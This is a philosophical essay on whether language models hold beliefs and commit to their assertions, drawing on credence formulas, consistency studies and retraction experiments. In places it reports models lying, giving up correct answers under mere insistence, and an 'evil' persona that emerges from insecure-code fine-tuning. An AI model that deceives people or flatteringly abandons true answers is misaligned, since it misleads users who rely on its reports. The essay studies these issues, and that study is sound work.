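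The probability of the word "yes" alone would be too low, because a model can also agree by saying "yeah" or "I couldn't agree more". Adding up the probabilities of all such replies still gives too low a number, because the model may avoid the question, perhaps by saying that an AI can't discuss such matters. So the proposal ignores evasive replies and compares assent only with dissent:

cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p))

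Here cr(p) is the model's credence in p. When the model is asked "Is it the case that p?", as(p) is the total probability of the replies that count as assent, and ds(p) is the total probability of those that count as dissent, such as "no" and "never". The formula gives a definite number as long as the model has some chance of assenting or dissenting.

Hofweber and his co-authors don't count replies such as "I am quite sure that p" as assent for this purpose. They want to ask whether a model that says it is sure has a high credence, and the comparison would be partly circular if those replies had helped to determine the credence.

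Suppose someone asks a model whether Pluto is smaller than the Moon. The model assents with probability 0.72, dissents with probability 0.08, and gives an evasive reply with probability 0.20. Excluding evasive replies, its credence is 0.72 / 0.80 = 0.90. In a fresh conversation, someone asks whether Pluto is *not* smaller than the Moon. The model now assents with probability 0.30 and dissents with probability 0.50, so its credence is 0.30 / 0.80 = 0.375.

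The two credences add up to 1.275, but probability theory requires credences in a claim and its negation to add up to 1, so the model's credences are incoherent. They are still well defined, because the formula doesn't require the model to assent to a negation exactly as often as it dissents from the original claim. Hofweber and his co-authors think a rational believer should meet that requirement, but they deliberately leave it out of the definition so that a model can have credences without being rational.

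James Joyce uses accuracy to explain what is wrong with incoherent credences. He measures inaccuracy with the Brier score, which sums the squared distances between each credence and the truth, counting true as 1 and false as 0. If Pluto is smaller than the Moon, the model scores 0.1² + 0.375², or about 0.151. If it isn't, the model scores 0.9² + 0.625², or about 1.201. Credences of 0.7625 and 0.2375, which do add up to 1, would score about 0.113 in the first case and 1.163 in the second. They are more accurate in both cases, so a model that aims at the truth should prefer them.

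A model trained only to predict text has no such reason to be coherent, since people on the internet contradict one another. The models people talk to have had both kinds of training. If one of them gives inconsistent answers, it may be failing to be rational, or it may have accurately learned the inconsistencies in its training text. Hofweber and his co-authors admit that it is hard to tell which.

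Some of the incoherence in the Pluto example may also come from the formula. English speakers often answer a negative question with "No, it isn't", which agrees with the negation. If part of the 0.50 comes from such replies, the formula counts assent as dissent. Hofweber and his co-authors consider whether what counts as assent might vary with the question. They doubt that there are plausible cases, but say that one could draw up separate lists of replies if there were. Negative questions look like a plausible case, though separate lists would solve the problem.

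In the running case, the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.70 and "no" 0.20. If we count only those two words, its credence that Sting is a police officer is 0.70 / 0.90, or about 0.78. The calculation doesn't use the probe's estimate that "yes" is probably wrong, so the proposal looks like a version of the assertion view.

The first of two important differences is that the formula uses the probabilities of all the answers a model might give, whereas the assertion view considers only the answer it does give. If we asked the model about Sting in many separate conversations, it would say "no" in about a fifth of them. On the assertion view, it would presumably believe in those conversations that he isn't a police officer. On Hofweber's proposal, it has the same credence of 0.78 in every conversation when the question is asked.

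The other is that Hofweber and his co-authors claim to describe only revealed belief, which is belief as shown by a model's answers to questions. They say their method won't work for models that can lie, since their answers could contradict their beliefs. To make sense of such a contradiction, we would need an account of what a model believes apart from the text it produces. They aren't sure such an account is possible, and don't try to give one. So they don't say that a contrary representation is mere information.

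Other researchers use similar terms to draw a different distinction. *Tall Tales at Different Scales* separates the beliefs a model states from those its behavior reveals, which can conflict. Mondal, Dolamic and colleagues (2024) use "Revealed Belief" for an evaluation based on how a model completes ordinary text, which they contrast with its stated answers to multiple-choice questions. A model's stated answers could therefore conflict with its revealed belief in their sense, whereas in Hofweber's sense the answers reveal the belief.

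### Measuring belief and defining it

The assertion view requires a model's answers to determine what it believes, as votes determine who won an election. The answers could instead be only evidence of its beliefs, as an exit poll is evidence of who won. A poll that disagrees with the votes is wrong, and in the same way other evidence, such as a probe's result, could show that an answer was misleading. If the answers determine the beliefs, no other evidence could show this.

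Hofweber and his co-authors call their formula a definition, but their exception for lying models suggests that they don't think it defines belief in general. If believing something just meant answering that way, no model could answer contrary to its beliefs, and the exception would be unnecessary.

*On the attribution of confidence* (2024) separates three questions about credences: what it means to say that a model has one, whether models have them, and whether existing techniques justify us in saying so. Defining credence by the formula would answer all three at once. It would answer the third too easily, because any number the formula produced would be correct by definition, even if the formula had misclassified "No, it isn't".

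Much of the practical work on belief in models treats a model's answers as measurements of its beliefs, though sometimes as poor ones. The blog post *Still no lie detector for LLMs*, by Levinstein and Herrmann, argues that asking a model what it believes isn't enough, because models sometimes hallucinate or lie. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) looks for answers that stay consistent across several related questions, and takes these to indicate a belief. A model can then contradict its beliefs in other statements. Larger models pass the consistency checks more often, so the method can attribute more beliefs to them.

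Smolin and Wilder draw the distinction most clearly. They treat the degree of belief, z, as a hidden quantity that each of a model's 16 outputs reflects with some noise. For a yes-or-no decision, they assume that

logit Pr(yes | z) = a + b · logit(z)

where the logit of a probability x is the logarithm of x / (1 − x). The number b determines how closely the decision follows the belief, and a helps determine how strong the belief has to be before "yes" becomes the likelier answer. Both can differ from one question to another.

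Suppose a model says that an event has a 60% chance of happening but turns down a bet on it at 2:1. If each answer defined a belief, the model would seem to have two conflicting beliefs. For Smolin and Wilder, both answers may reflect the same z, with the model setting too high a threshold for accepting bets. They can also ask which questions measure z best, and they found that a model's stated probability is a relatively good measure, particularly in the most capable models. This finding would have been trivial if they had defined belief as the stated probability.

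Their method does rely on a norm, because they interpret a model's outputs by how a roughly rational agent would act. Wilder explains in a blog post that some such norm is unavoidable, since any behavior would make sense given strange enough beliefs and preferences. But this doesn't make the beliefs commitments, because researchers can use the norm to interpret the model whether or not the model holds itself to any norm.

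These results give some support to the first claim of the assertion view, as a rule of thumb. When a capable model answers a direct question, its answer is usually good evidence of what it believes, where "what it believes" means whatever best predicts its other outputs.

One result also bears on the second claim. Smolin and Wilder tried giving each case two hidden numbers instead of one, which would allow for two beliefs or dispositions. If models often had one belief that shaped their stated probabilities and a conflicting one that shaped their decisions, the second number should have improved the predictions, but it made no detectable difference. This is some evidence that a model usually has only one belief about a patient's kidneys or a player's role in Werewolf. But nobody had selected those cases for a disagreement between a probe and the model's answer, like the one about Sting.

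## Whether a language model can commit itself to anything

Smolin and Wilder could measure a model's degree of belief without assuming that the model had committed itself to anything. The assertion view has to assume that it has, because its third premise is that a model's sincere answers are its avowals, and an avowal commits whoever makes it. Most philosophers who write about this ask instead whether a model can assert anything. Asserting requires less than avowing, since a lie is an assertion but not an avowal. If models can't even assert, the third premise is false.

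Suppose Priya is on an island and asks a chatbot when the last ferry leaves. It answers "9:40", but the ferry leaves at 8:40, and she spends the night on a bench by the harbor. If the man in the ticket office had told her 9:40, he would owe her an apology, or at least an explanation, but it isn't obvious that anything owes her one when the mistake comes from a chatbot.

### Being open to sanction

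Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, set two conditions for being able to assert. The first is that a system's outputs must have a descriptive function, meaning roughly that they are supposed to be true or informative. Pre-training alone isn't enough, as on Hofweber's account of belief, but models that developers have fine-tuned for correctness, or for sticking to their sources, may meet this condition. Priya's chatbot probably meets it, since giving people information is a large part of its purpose.

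The second condition is that the people a system talks to can sanction it. Butlin and Viebahn think this follows from assertion being a social practice with norms. Williams and Bayne (2024) explain in *Chatting with Bots* that sanction in this sense has three parts: people keep track of how credible the speaker is, the speaker is sensitive to this, and losing credibility is bad for the speaker.

The first part is present when Priya stops trusting the chatbot about ferries. The second may be present too, because developers use people's ratings to adjust their models. But Butlin and Viebahn think the third is missing. They considered LaMDA and Sparrow, two early chatbots from Google and DeepMind, and concluded that nothing could be good or bad for these chatbots because they had no interests.

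They show why the third part matters with the example of a thermometer that has a button for reporting wrong readings. After enough reports, it cleans and recalibrates itself. People keep track of its accuracy and it responds, but it still seems wrong to say that the thermometer asserts that the room is at 21 degrees, or that pressing the button punishes it.

The condition concerns what a speaker is capable of, so people can meet it even when they have nothing to lose by asserting something false. A tourist who misdirects you at a bus stop may fly home that evening and never hear about it, but he still meets the condition because he would mind if his friends stopped believing him.

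It is harder to say whether models have interests. Butlin and Viebahn don't define the term, but they suggest that a system would probably have to be conscious, or care about some feature of itself or its surroundings. The second possibility deserves more attention than it once did. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) lists several arguments that models have mental states of some kind, including Butlin's argument that they can form something like desires. If the chatbot in some thin sense wants Priya to catch her ferry, it gets less of what it wants when she ignores its advice. But that may not be enough to give it interests, since a chess program also gets less of what it aims at when it loses a rook, and few people think this is bad for the program.

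### Asserting by degrees

Williams and Bayne think there is a good case that chatbots assert things. Chatbots have the function of informing people, and they seem to switch between kinds of speech. If Priya asks for a story and the chatbot writes that the last ferry sails at midnight, she has no complaint, but its answer of "9:40" to her question is a mistake. People who worry about chatbots "hallucinating" rely on this difference. Much like people who have asserted something, chatbots also defend the claim, give reasons for it, usually avoid contradicting it straight away, and often withdraw it when someone shows that it is wrong.

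There is also a good case against it. A chatbot that has learned only from text may not understand what a ferry is. It may also lack beliefs and intentions, and Bernard Williams thought that asserting involves deciding to say something that may or may not match what one believes. Paul Grice's influential account requires more. The speaker must intend the hearer to believe something, to recognize this intention, and to form the belief partly because she recognizes the intention. That takes reasoning about other minds, which Williams and Bayne judged in 2024 to be brittle at best in language models. There are also objections about norms, such as Butlin and Viebahn's.

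Williams and Bayne reply that most of these objections show only that chatbots have the relevant capacities in part. They compare chatbots to a toddler who answers "zoo!" when someone asks what she did today. She may have a hazy idea of what a zoo is, little sense of what her listener already knows, and no reputation to protect. Yet she is doing something like what her older brother does when he says that they went to the zoo. Williams and Bayne call this proto-assertion, and they think chatbots do it too, with different strengths. A chatbot has a firmer grasp of many words than a toddler and can explain itself much better. The thermometer doesn't make proto-assertions, because it can't defend its readings or switch from stating to joking, and it has nothing much like a belief.

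This seems a sensible description of chatbots, but it is awkward for the assertion view, because we don't treat a toddler who says "zoo!" as committed to anything. Green and Michel, two philosophers whom Williams and Bayne discuss, doubt that asserting or promising can come in degrees. That may be too strict, since a seven-year-old who falsely says she has fed the cat is told off, though more mildly than an adult would be. So the model may partly commit itself when it says "yes" about Sting.

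If so, the assertion view implies only that the model partly believes he is a police officer. The contrary representation may also have some features of a belief, since Williams and Bayne themselves cite evidence that models have somewhat belief-like representations that help cause what they write. If a defender counts the "yes" as a belief because it meets some of the conditions for commitment, they can't exclude the representation for meeting only some of the conditions for belief.

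### Respect and make-believe

Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, argues that current models can't assert anything, because of what partners in a conversation owe each other:

1. A cooperative speaker must have discursive respect for her listener. That means she is disposed to take the listener's goal in the conversation properly into account and to act accordingly.
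2. Present-day models can't have discursive respect.
3. So present-day models can't be cooperative speakers.
4. To assert something, one must be able to pass on knowledge in the way people do when their assertions succeed.
5. Nobody can do that without being able to speak cooperatively.
6. So present-day models can't assert anything.

Premise 2 is surprising, because a language model seems capable of discursive respect as Almotahari defines it. If the chatbot asks Priya which harbor she is leaving from before it answers, it seems to be taking her goal into account. Almotahari defends the premise on moral grounds. He argues that when people cooperate, anyone who benefits from another's respect ought to return it, and is mooching if she doesn't. He thinks we don't owe models this kind of respect, so they can't have any for us.

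But one could also reason that if the chatbot does have the disposition he describes, then either Priya owes it a little consideration or this kind of respect doesn't always have to be returned. Most people feel they owe a chatbot nothing, but that feeling is weak evidence about what a chatbot can do.

The argument also concerns assertion as a way of passing on knowledge, and a speaker may need less to be committed than to pass on knowledge. Suppose a hotel owner tells Priya that the boat leaves at 9:40 so that she will miss it and book a room. He has no respect for her, but she can still hold him to what he said. Almotahari can reply that the hotel owner is *able* to cooperate. He is, but Priya can hold him to his word because he gave it, and it is hard to see what his ability to cooperate adds.

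In *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, Mallory (2023) goes further and argues that chatbots' outputs literally mean nothing. On most theories, words get their meaning from speakers' intentions, from the conventions speakers follow, or from the right causal links to the world, and Mallory thinks the chatbots of the time had none of these. In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) use ambiguous sentences to argue for the same conclusion. When Sita says "A bat is stuck in the window," her intention determines whether "bat" means an animal or a piece of sports equipment. If a model has no such intentions, nothing determines which claim it has made.

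Mallory thinks people treat a chatbot as a speaker in a game of make-believe, much as a child treats a doll as a baby, and are not deluded. In the 1960s, Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a therapist. His secretary had watched him work on it for months, but after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room. Weizenbaum saw this as delusional thinking, but Mallory thinks she was imagining a therapist while knowing that there wasn't one. People can also learn facts from such games. If you hear that the town of Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot, you imagine Italy as a boot and find out where Crotone is.

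According to fictionalism, the model believes that Sting is a police officer only within the game. The contrary representation belongs to a machine outside the game, so the two don't conflict. Williams and Bayne object that fictionalism treats chatbots and calculators as the same kind of prop, although a chatbot is much closer to being a speaker. Their objection seems right, and Mallory allows that the view may not fit future systems.

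Make-believe is also a strange description of what Priya did. She relied on the answer as she would have relied on a printed timetable, without imagining that someone had told her the time of the ferry. But if the timetable is the better comparison, she should complain to whoever is responsible for the model, as she would complain to whoever printed a wrong timetable.

### Who answers for a chatbot's answer

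Philip Nickel proposes that a machine's words are ultimately the responsibility of a person or company, or of nobody. He compares the machine to an eight-year-old girl whose father sends her to buy flour. The girl does the talking, but her father is responsible for the request. Green and Michel describe a similar proxy, an AI system that issues traffic fines for a police department, which implicitly endorses whatever the system writes.

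A general-purpose chatbot is different, as Williams and Bayne point out, because usually nobody stands behind its answers in this way. No one at the company has considered when the island's ferries leave. Williams and Bayne also repeat a dilemma from Butlin and Viebahn. A proxy who only reads out a script isn't the one making the assertion, but one who can choose her own words is asserting something about what her employer thinks, which requires the same capacities any other speaker needs.

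Löhr, in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, thinks the proxy view also fails because a company's responsibility for its products is less personal than a speaker's responsibility for what he asserts. The man in the ticket office would be answerable to Priya, and not to a stranger, for the truth of what he told her.

Löhr imagines a future assistant called Alexa 2.0 that keeps learning in its owner's home. The owner tells it to turn on the oven at six and comes back to cold food. Amazon can say that the device works as advertised and needs time to learn. If the mistakes continued for months, Amazon would be liable for selling a defective product, but no human or company would be responsible for the false statement itself. Löhr concludes that we must either extend the notion of responsibility to some chatbots, which he prefers, or accept that they don't really speak, which would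 leave us without words for what they do.

I think Löhr excuses Amazon too easily. A ferry company can owe Priya an apology for what a trainee told her, even though everyone expects trainees to make mistakes and nobody could have predicted that one. An AI company could promise to stand behind its chatbot's answers in the same way. And even if no human is responsible for a statement, it doesn't follow that the chatbot is.

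Löhr is right, though, that standing behind an answer is different from giving it. *No Certificate, No Categorical Speech Act* (2026) adds that accepting responsibility for a claim doesn't provide grounds for it. In Brandom's terms, a company could commit itself to 9:40 without being entitled to it.

### What would bear the commitment

Suppose instead that the commitment belongs to the model. We then have to say what we mean by "the model", because it could be any of several things, and Priya could not hold all of them to account. For example, when she complains that the ferry left at 8:40, the chatbot apologizes and uses the right time for the rest of the conversation. But if she starts a new conversation the next day, and the system has no memory feature, it may say 9:40 again.

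If her correction counts as the sanction, she is sanctioning the conversation. This could make sense on the view Chalmers defends in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, that we talk to "quasi-agents" with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires, each a virtual entity tied to the memory of a conversation. The forum post *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* compares this to an online shopping cart, which remains a single cart and keeps its contents even if computers in several places maintain it.

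Beckmann and Butlin report that he rejects the model itself, meaning its architecture and weights, because it is an abstract function, doesn't change during a conversation, and behaves too differently in different contexts to have a single character. The last two reasons also count against it as a bearer of commitments. The weights that produced the answer "9:40" for Priya were the same after she complained. In the running case, the same weights would produce "yes" about Sting in some conversations and "no" in others.

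The hardware is no better a candidate for the thing that makes a commitment. A server in New York may process one message in a conversation and a server in Texas the next, while both also process other people's conversations.

Chalmers also distinguishes a virtual instance, which is one model running in one conversation, from a thread, which continues when another model takes over. A system might, for instance, pass a hard question to a slower model that reasons for longer. Chalmers favors the thread, whereas Beckmann and Butlin find the virtual instance a better candidate. Thinking about commitments gives some support to each view. A clerk who takes over a ticket office at noon ought to correct any mistake the morning clerk told people, if he finds it in the notes, which suggests that responsibility for an assertion can carry over along a thread. But the morning clerk is still the one who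 made the assertion, which supports the virtual instance.

Jonathan Birch thinks that nothing persists through a conversation in the way a mind would. In his view, only the transcript and the weights link one step to the next. Beckmann and Butlin reply that a model also stores intermediate results for every token and uses them to process later tokens. In Llama 3 70B, the prediction at token 101 uses 64,000 of these stored results (8 attention heads in each of 80 layers, for 100 earlier tokens).

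The number is less decisive than it looks, because the same model could recompute all of these results from the transcript. A commitment may not need such a rich connection. A company is still bound by a contract after everyone who signed it has left, because there is a record and someone is accountable to it. A transcript similarly records who said what. *Asymmetric Communication* would still object that the model itself doesn't keep score.

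The main problem with the conversation is that it is so short. Schlangen (2025) said in a keynote that something is a commitment only if breaking it can have consequences, though mild annoyance may be enough. There can be consequences during the conversation, since Priya may be annoyed, stop believing the chatbot and check its other answers. Once she closes the window, she has nothing to complain to.

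Retraining has more lasting effects. If Priya gives the answer a thumbs-down, the developer might use her rating, along with thousands of others, to adjust the weights. The bearer of the commitment would then be the series of versions that training produces, since the next version has different weights from the one that misled her.

But retraining looks less like accepting criticism than an apology in the conversation does. It is more like recalibrating the thermometer, since, as Hofweber and his co-authors noted about fine-tuning, the model isn't responding to reasons. *Commentary on LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons* similarly contrasts children, who learn to respond to norms as norms, with fine-tuned models, which gain only statistical associations. But statistical training might itself produce the ability to respond to norms. To find out, we would have to see how the retrained model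 responds to criticism, because retraining alone doesn't show that it has this ability.

Training also shapes the character a model plays by default, such as the assistant that Anthropic calls Claude. Beckmann and Butlin take two views based on such characters seriously, one tied to a single conversation and one to the model as a whole. Part of their evidence is that fine-tuning a model to write insecure code can give it an "evil" persona that also appears in unrelated contexts.

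If the commitments belong to the character, role-play is easy to explain. When Llama plays Darwin, the Darwin character is committed to the luminiferous aether and the usual assistant isn't. The assistant also outlasts any one conversation, so Priya could take up her complaint the next morning. It wouldn't remember her, but forgetting a commitment doesn't cancel it. A woman with amnesia still owes the money she borrowed, and she can accept this when someone shows her the signed agreement. Priya could likewise show the assistant yesterday's transcript. But the same character may be telling one person 9:40 and another 8:40 at the same moment, with no way of noticing.

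The company is the easiest to sanction. It has a reputation and money to lose, it keeps records of complaints, and a court can make it pay. But its liability doesn't make the chatbot's answer an avowal, because the company has no view about the ferry.

The choice of bearer also affects how we should describe the contrary representation in the running case. If the company is committed to Sting's being a police officer, the representation isn't part of the company, so there is no conflict within one believer. Strictly speaking, the weights don't contain the representation either, because it is a pattern in the activations. The conversation is the most plausible bearer of both the "yes" and the contrary representation, so the assertion view fits it best. The conversation also produces the answer and can change it when someone objects.

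### Knowing the rules of assertion

A system committed in Bilgrami's sense must be ready to accept criticism of what it asserts, which seems to require some grasp of what asserting involves. In October 2026, Zheng and colleagues tested language models for this grasp using Moore's paradox, the absurdity of asserting something while denying that one believes it. The 12 models were Claude Haiku 5.5 and eleven with publicly available weights. The researchers made three sentences from each of 200 propositions, such as "The side gate is closed", by adding "but that's okay", "but I don't believe that" or "but it isn't". The models had to say whether each sentence made sense if Robin said it sincerely.

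Overall, the models accepted the "okay" sentences most often, the Moorean sentences ("but I don't believe that") less often, and the contradictions least often. People rank them in the same order. Rewording the Moorean sentences didn't make any family of models accept them more often on average, so the models weren't just responding to a familiar string of words.

In the next test, Robin again reads from her worksheet in class, but adds a comment of her own, "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that." This makes sense because she is only reading the first half. To check whether the classroom story simply made every sentence more acceptable, the test also included the "okay" sentences and "It's my turn, but I don't believe that", which isn't on the worksheet. The table shows the change in acceptance, in percentage points, when Robin reads from the worksheet instead of making an ordinary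 statement. Each model did the test with and without writing out its reasoning first.

| Sentence | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Moorean sentence, first half read aloud | +53 | +40 |
| "Okay" sentence, first half read aloud | +6 | +15 |
| "It's my turn, but I don't believe that" | −4 | +10 |

So most of the models responded to whether Robin was asserting the sentence or reading it. The effect was clearer when the models reasoned, because without reasoning the story also made the other sentences somewhat more acceptable.

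Zheng and colleagues then tested whether the models base these judgments on what a speaker would be likely to say. For 50 of the propositions, the models rated how likely Robin was to say each of four things in each of 12 situations. Separately, the researchers told the models what Robin had said and asked how likely she was to be in each situation. If a model bases its judgments as a listener on what a speaker would be likely to say, the two sets of ratings should match.

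In one situation, Robin has good evidence that a glass skywalk is safe but doesn't believe it. In the speaker's role, most of the models allowed her to say that it isn't safe and ruled out "It's safe, but I don't believe it is." This fits the rule that people should assert only what they believe, even when their evidence points the other way. But in the listener's role, many of the same models accepted the skywalk situation as a possible explanation for the Moorean sentence they had ruled out.

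Such mismatches were common. With reasoning, the models as listeners accepted 27% to 58% of the situations they had ruled out as speakers, depending on the model family. Without reasoning, the range was 2% to 34%. The Qwen models and Haiku also named Moore in more than 89% of their written reasoning. Zheng and colleagues conclude that models have learned the paradox as a fact about sentences, not as a requirement on speakers.

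The mismatch may partly reflect the listener's task. Someone who hears that Robin said something so odd has to explain it, and she might settle on the skywalk story even though she would never have predicted the remark. The benchmark is an ideal listener, and people might not match it either.

A more important limit is that both tasks are about Robin. Even as the "speaker", a model only estimates what Robin would say and doesn't assert anything itself. A chess commentator knows that a player in check must get out of it, but isn't obliged to make a move. Conversely, a driver is bound by a speed limit he hasn't noticed. So the experiment gives some support to Williams and Bayne's view that chatbots may at least implicitly encode the norms of assertion, but it doesn't show that those norms bind a model.

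To tell whether a language model can commit itself to anything, we would have to look at how it treats its own assertions. Suppose a chatbot tells Priya that the last ferry leaves at 9:40, then plans her evening around a last ferry at 8:40. If she points this out, we can see whether it treats the inconsistency as a mistake it has to correct.

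## Whether stated answers hold up as commitments do

A chatbot might tell Priya that the last ferry leaves at 9:40 and then plan her evening around an 8:40 departure, but committed people make mistakes like this too. Ana might be committed to the claim that her clock is fast and still run for the bus most mornings. So before looking at how consistent models are, we have to work out which mistakes a committed speaker could make and which would show that there was no commitment.

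### Four marks of commitment

If the chatbot is bound by its answer of 9:40, we should expect four things:

1. It gives the same answer if Priya rewords the question, for instance by asking how late she can stay on the island.
2. It accepts the consequences, such as that she has time for a dinner that ends at nine.
3. It withdraws the answer if she shows it a timetable that says 8:40, but not if she just keeps telling it to change its mind.
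4. If she points out that two of its answers contradict each other, it gives up at least one of them and sticks to the correction.

A chatbot that answers differently when a question is reworded, or misses a consequence of what it said, may only be failing to live up to its commitment. Bilgrami allows that this can happen often, as long as the speaker tries to do better. *First-Personal Self-Knowledge* adds that we can hold people responsible for not bringing their dispositions into line with their commitments, which makes sense only if they still have those commitments when they fail to meet them. So a long list of inconsistent answers would show that a model is unreliable, but not that it has no commitments.

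A bad response to criticism is more serious. On Coliva's account, nobody can be committed to a claim while knowingly assenting to its negation. If Priya puts the two ferry times side by side and the chatbot stands by both, it isn't committed to either. If it apologizes and then repeats the mistake, that could be another lapse. But if it does this every time, it is hard to see the apologies as attempts to do better.

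Retraction is the hardest to judge, because a model can fail in two ways. One is that it might refuse to change its answer when it sees the timetable. *If You Can't Change What You Believe, You Don't Believe It* argues that believers must be *able* to revise their beliefs in response to counter-evidence, though they needn't be strongly inclined to. By that standard, a single refusal is little evidence that the model doesn't believe its answer, but a model that could never change its answer wouldn't believe it.

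Or the model might give in when Priya merely insists. Doing so once doesn't count for much against a commitment, since people also drop claims for bad reasons and may still have been committed to them until then. A general tendency to give in counts for more. If the model would drop any answer for anyone who pushed, its agreement with Priya's criticism would mean very little, because it would have agreed just as readily if she had criticized the right answer.

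### Rewording and consequences

Smolin and Wilder's experiment is the best evidence about rewording and consequences. They used 16 prompts for each case, three to ask for a probability in different formats and 13 to ask for a decision. In the kidney cases, for example, they asked a model how likely a patient was to have the disease and, separately, whether to test the patient.

Twelve of the decisions came in three wordings that ought to lead to the same choice. One was a bet that wins r points if the patient has the disease and loses one point otherwise. If p is the probability of disease, the bet is worth taking when

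p · r − (1 − p) > 0, or in other words when p > 1 / (r + 1)

With r = 2, a model should accept the bet if its probability that the patient is ill is above one in three. Another wording described missing a sick patient as r times as bad as a false alarm, which gives the same threshold. The third wording gave only the threshold.

Smolin and Wilder inferred a single degree of belief from some of a capable model's answers and used it to rank the rest, correctly about 80 to 95% of the time. This held whether they predicted decisions from probabilities or probabilities from decisions. When they fitted their formula on two of the areas and applied it to the third, their predictions stayed accurate for capable models but became much less accurate for weaker ones.

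In the best models, the stated probability alone achieved more than 90% of the above-chance predictive performance of all the other answers combined.

An earlier experiment with models that are now old had a much worse result. Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models*, asked seven models for probabilities on 366 open questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, then had them bet at the market's odds. No model bet on the side its own probability favored in more than 79% of cases, and the GPT-4o models often did so in fewer than half. Six of the seven could pick the right side of a bet on a coin toss, so a failure to understand betting doesn't fully explain the result.

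Smolin and Wilder found a milder version of this. The weaker models they tested often required a higher probability to take a bet than to act on a stated threshold, even though the choices were equivalent. This difference largely disappeared in the strongest models.

If a model is told to maximize its points but turns down a bet that its own stated probability favors, a commitment theorist would say that it has failed to accept a consequence of what it said, and that we can criticize it for this. On Smolin and Wilder's account of belief, the model may only have set its threshold for betting too high.

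The experiment supports using a capable model's answers as evidence of its beliefs, but not the view that the belief consists in the answer, since comparing any one output with the other 15 can show that it was misleading. Good predictions don't establish a commitment either. Anyone watching Ben leave his flat could predict his departures by supposing that he thinks the clock is fast, though Ben would deny that it is. To find out about commitments, Smolin and Wilder would have had to show each model its own inconsistent answers and see how it responded. They also accept that a skeptic could agree with all of their results and still deny that models have beliefs.

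Another of their results affects what we can expect from rewording. They had two models each reason about the same case five times, then asked for a probability several times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in a model's answers to the same case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. Predictions generally worked better when the evidence came from the same piece of reasoning, but evidence from a different one still helped.

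So if Priya hears 9:40 in one conversation and 8:40 in another, the chatbot may have weighed the question twice and reached different conclusions, as people sometimes do on different days. If commitments belong to the conversation, neither answer breaks a commitment made in the other. A change within one conversation is harder to excuse. *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models* (Tsujimura, Rikters and colleagues, 2026) tested for this with multiple-choice questions on which any option would be correct, so that a model couldn't fail just because the question was too hard. Increasing model size alone didn't make models more consistent as the text went on, but further training on code and mathematics helped.

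Giving the same answer repeatedly is also weaker evidence of commitment than it seems. In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues found that models could answer a factual question with perfect consistency, then change their answers under mild interference from the context. They recommend checking whether a model's answers to related questions are consistent with each other, which is closer to testing whether it accepts the consequences of what it says.

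### Retraction for reasons and under pressure

Early chatbots gave up correct answers easily when challenged. In *Can ChatGPT Defend its Belief in Truth?*, Wang, Yue and Sun (2023) had ChatGPT solve problems in mathematics, logic and common sense, then argued for a wrong answer. ChatGPT abandoned its correct solutions in many cases, often in response to absurd arguments.

In *Do Large Language Models Defend Their Beliefs Consistently?*, Pal and colleagues tested whether models defend the answers they are sure of more than the ones they are unsure of. They call a model that does so "belief-consistent", however often it gives way overall. They asked seven models questions on code, general knowledge, graduate-level science and school mathematics, then challenged the answers without giving reasons, with replies such as "Your answer to the initial question is incorrect". Separately, they measured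 a model's confidence by asking it whether its answer was true and comparing the probabilities of "T" and "F".

The researchers sorted each model's answers into ten groups by confidence. A score of +1 means that the share of answers the model kept rose from each group to the next more confident one, and −1 means that it fell every time. The table shows the average scores of the four commercial models and how many of their right and wrong answers they kept.

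| Model | Score | Right answers kept | Wrong answers kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 0.84 | 77% | 60% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.88 | 69% | 61% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.44 | 61% | 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.56 | 67% | 52% |

The scores varied widely between subjects. The small model Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.99 on school mathematics but −0.89 on general knowledge, where it was more likely to drop an answer the more confident it was.

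A model can score high and still give up nearly all its answers, because the score depends only on the order of the groups. A model that kept 10% of its most confident answers and 1% of its least confident ones could score +1. Gemini 2.5 Pro has the lowest score in the table but was the best at keeping its right answers while dropping its wrong ones. In school mathematics it kept 79% of its right answers and none of its few wrong ones, perhaps because it rechecked its work and found the mistakes. This behavior is closer to retracting for a reason than anything the score measures.

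Still, the commercial models gave up between about a quarter and two fifths of their right answers because someone told them they were wrong. That can be reasonable, since if Priya lives on the island, her saying "that's wrong" is some evidence about the ferry. But the models had no information about who was challenging them, and they often dropped answers to mathematics problems they could have checked.

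Models also had trouble with real evidence. Pal and colleagues showed the models part of a patient's medical data, asked for the probability of diabetes, then revealed the rest and asked again. For six of the seven models, the second probability predicted the diagnosis less well than the first.

*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran et al., 2025) found two opposing biases that make models both stubborn and easy to sway. The study measured a model's confidence in an answer while hiding from the model that it had given that answer, which is impossible with people. When an answer was identified as their own, models became more confident in it and less likely to change it. But they also gave far too much weight to advice that contradicted them, compared with advice that agreed.

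Having said that the ferry leaves at 9:40 gives the chatbot a reason to defend or correct that answer when someone questions it, but no reason to think the answer is true. So the first bias may not be a sign of commitment, even though it makes a model stand by what it said.

Some retractions seem to involve more than politeness. *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026) describes models that rated their confidence from 0 to 5 while someone tried to persuade them over several rounds. When a model changed its answer, its confidence had started at 4.2 on average and dropped a little each round. Models that began less confident changed their answers sooner. This resembles a person slowly losing her conviction, but one explanation the paper offers is that the ratings are only a surface signal, weakly linked to any stable internal state.

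Models can also drop a true claim when nobody has challenged it. In *Representational and Behavioral Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) asked sixteen open models whether statements such as "The city of Surat is located in India" were true, false or neither. They then put a list of 100 statements about invented things, such as a city called Norminsk in a place called Jamoates, before the question and asked again. In the worst case, a model stopped calling 36.3% of the true statements true. Statements from familiar fiction, such as one placing the cartoon city of Bikini Bottom in the Pacific Ocean, had a much smaller effect.

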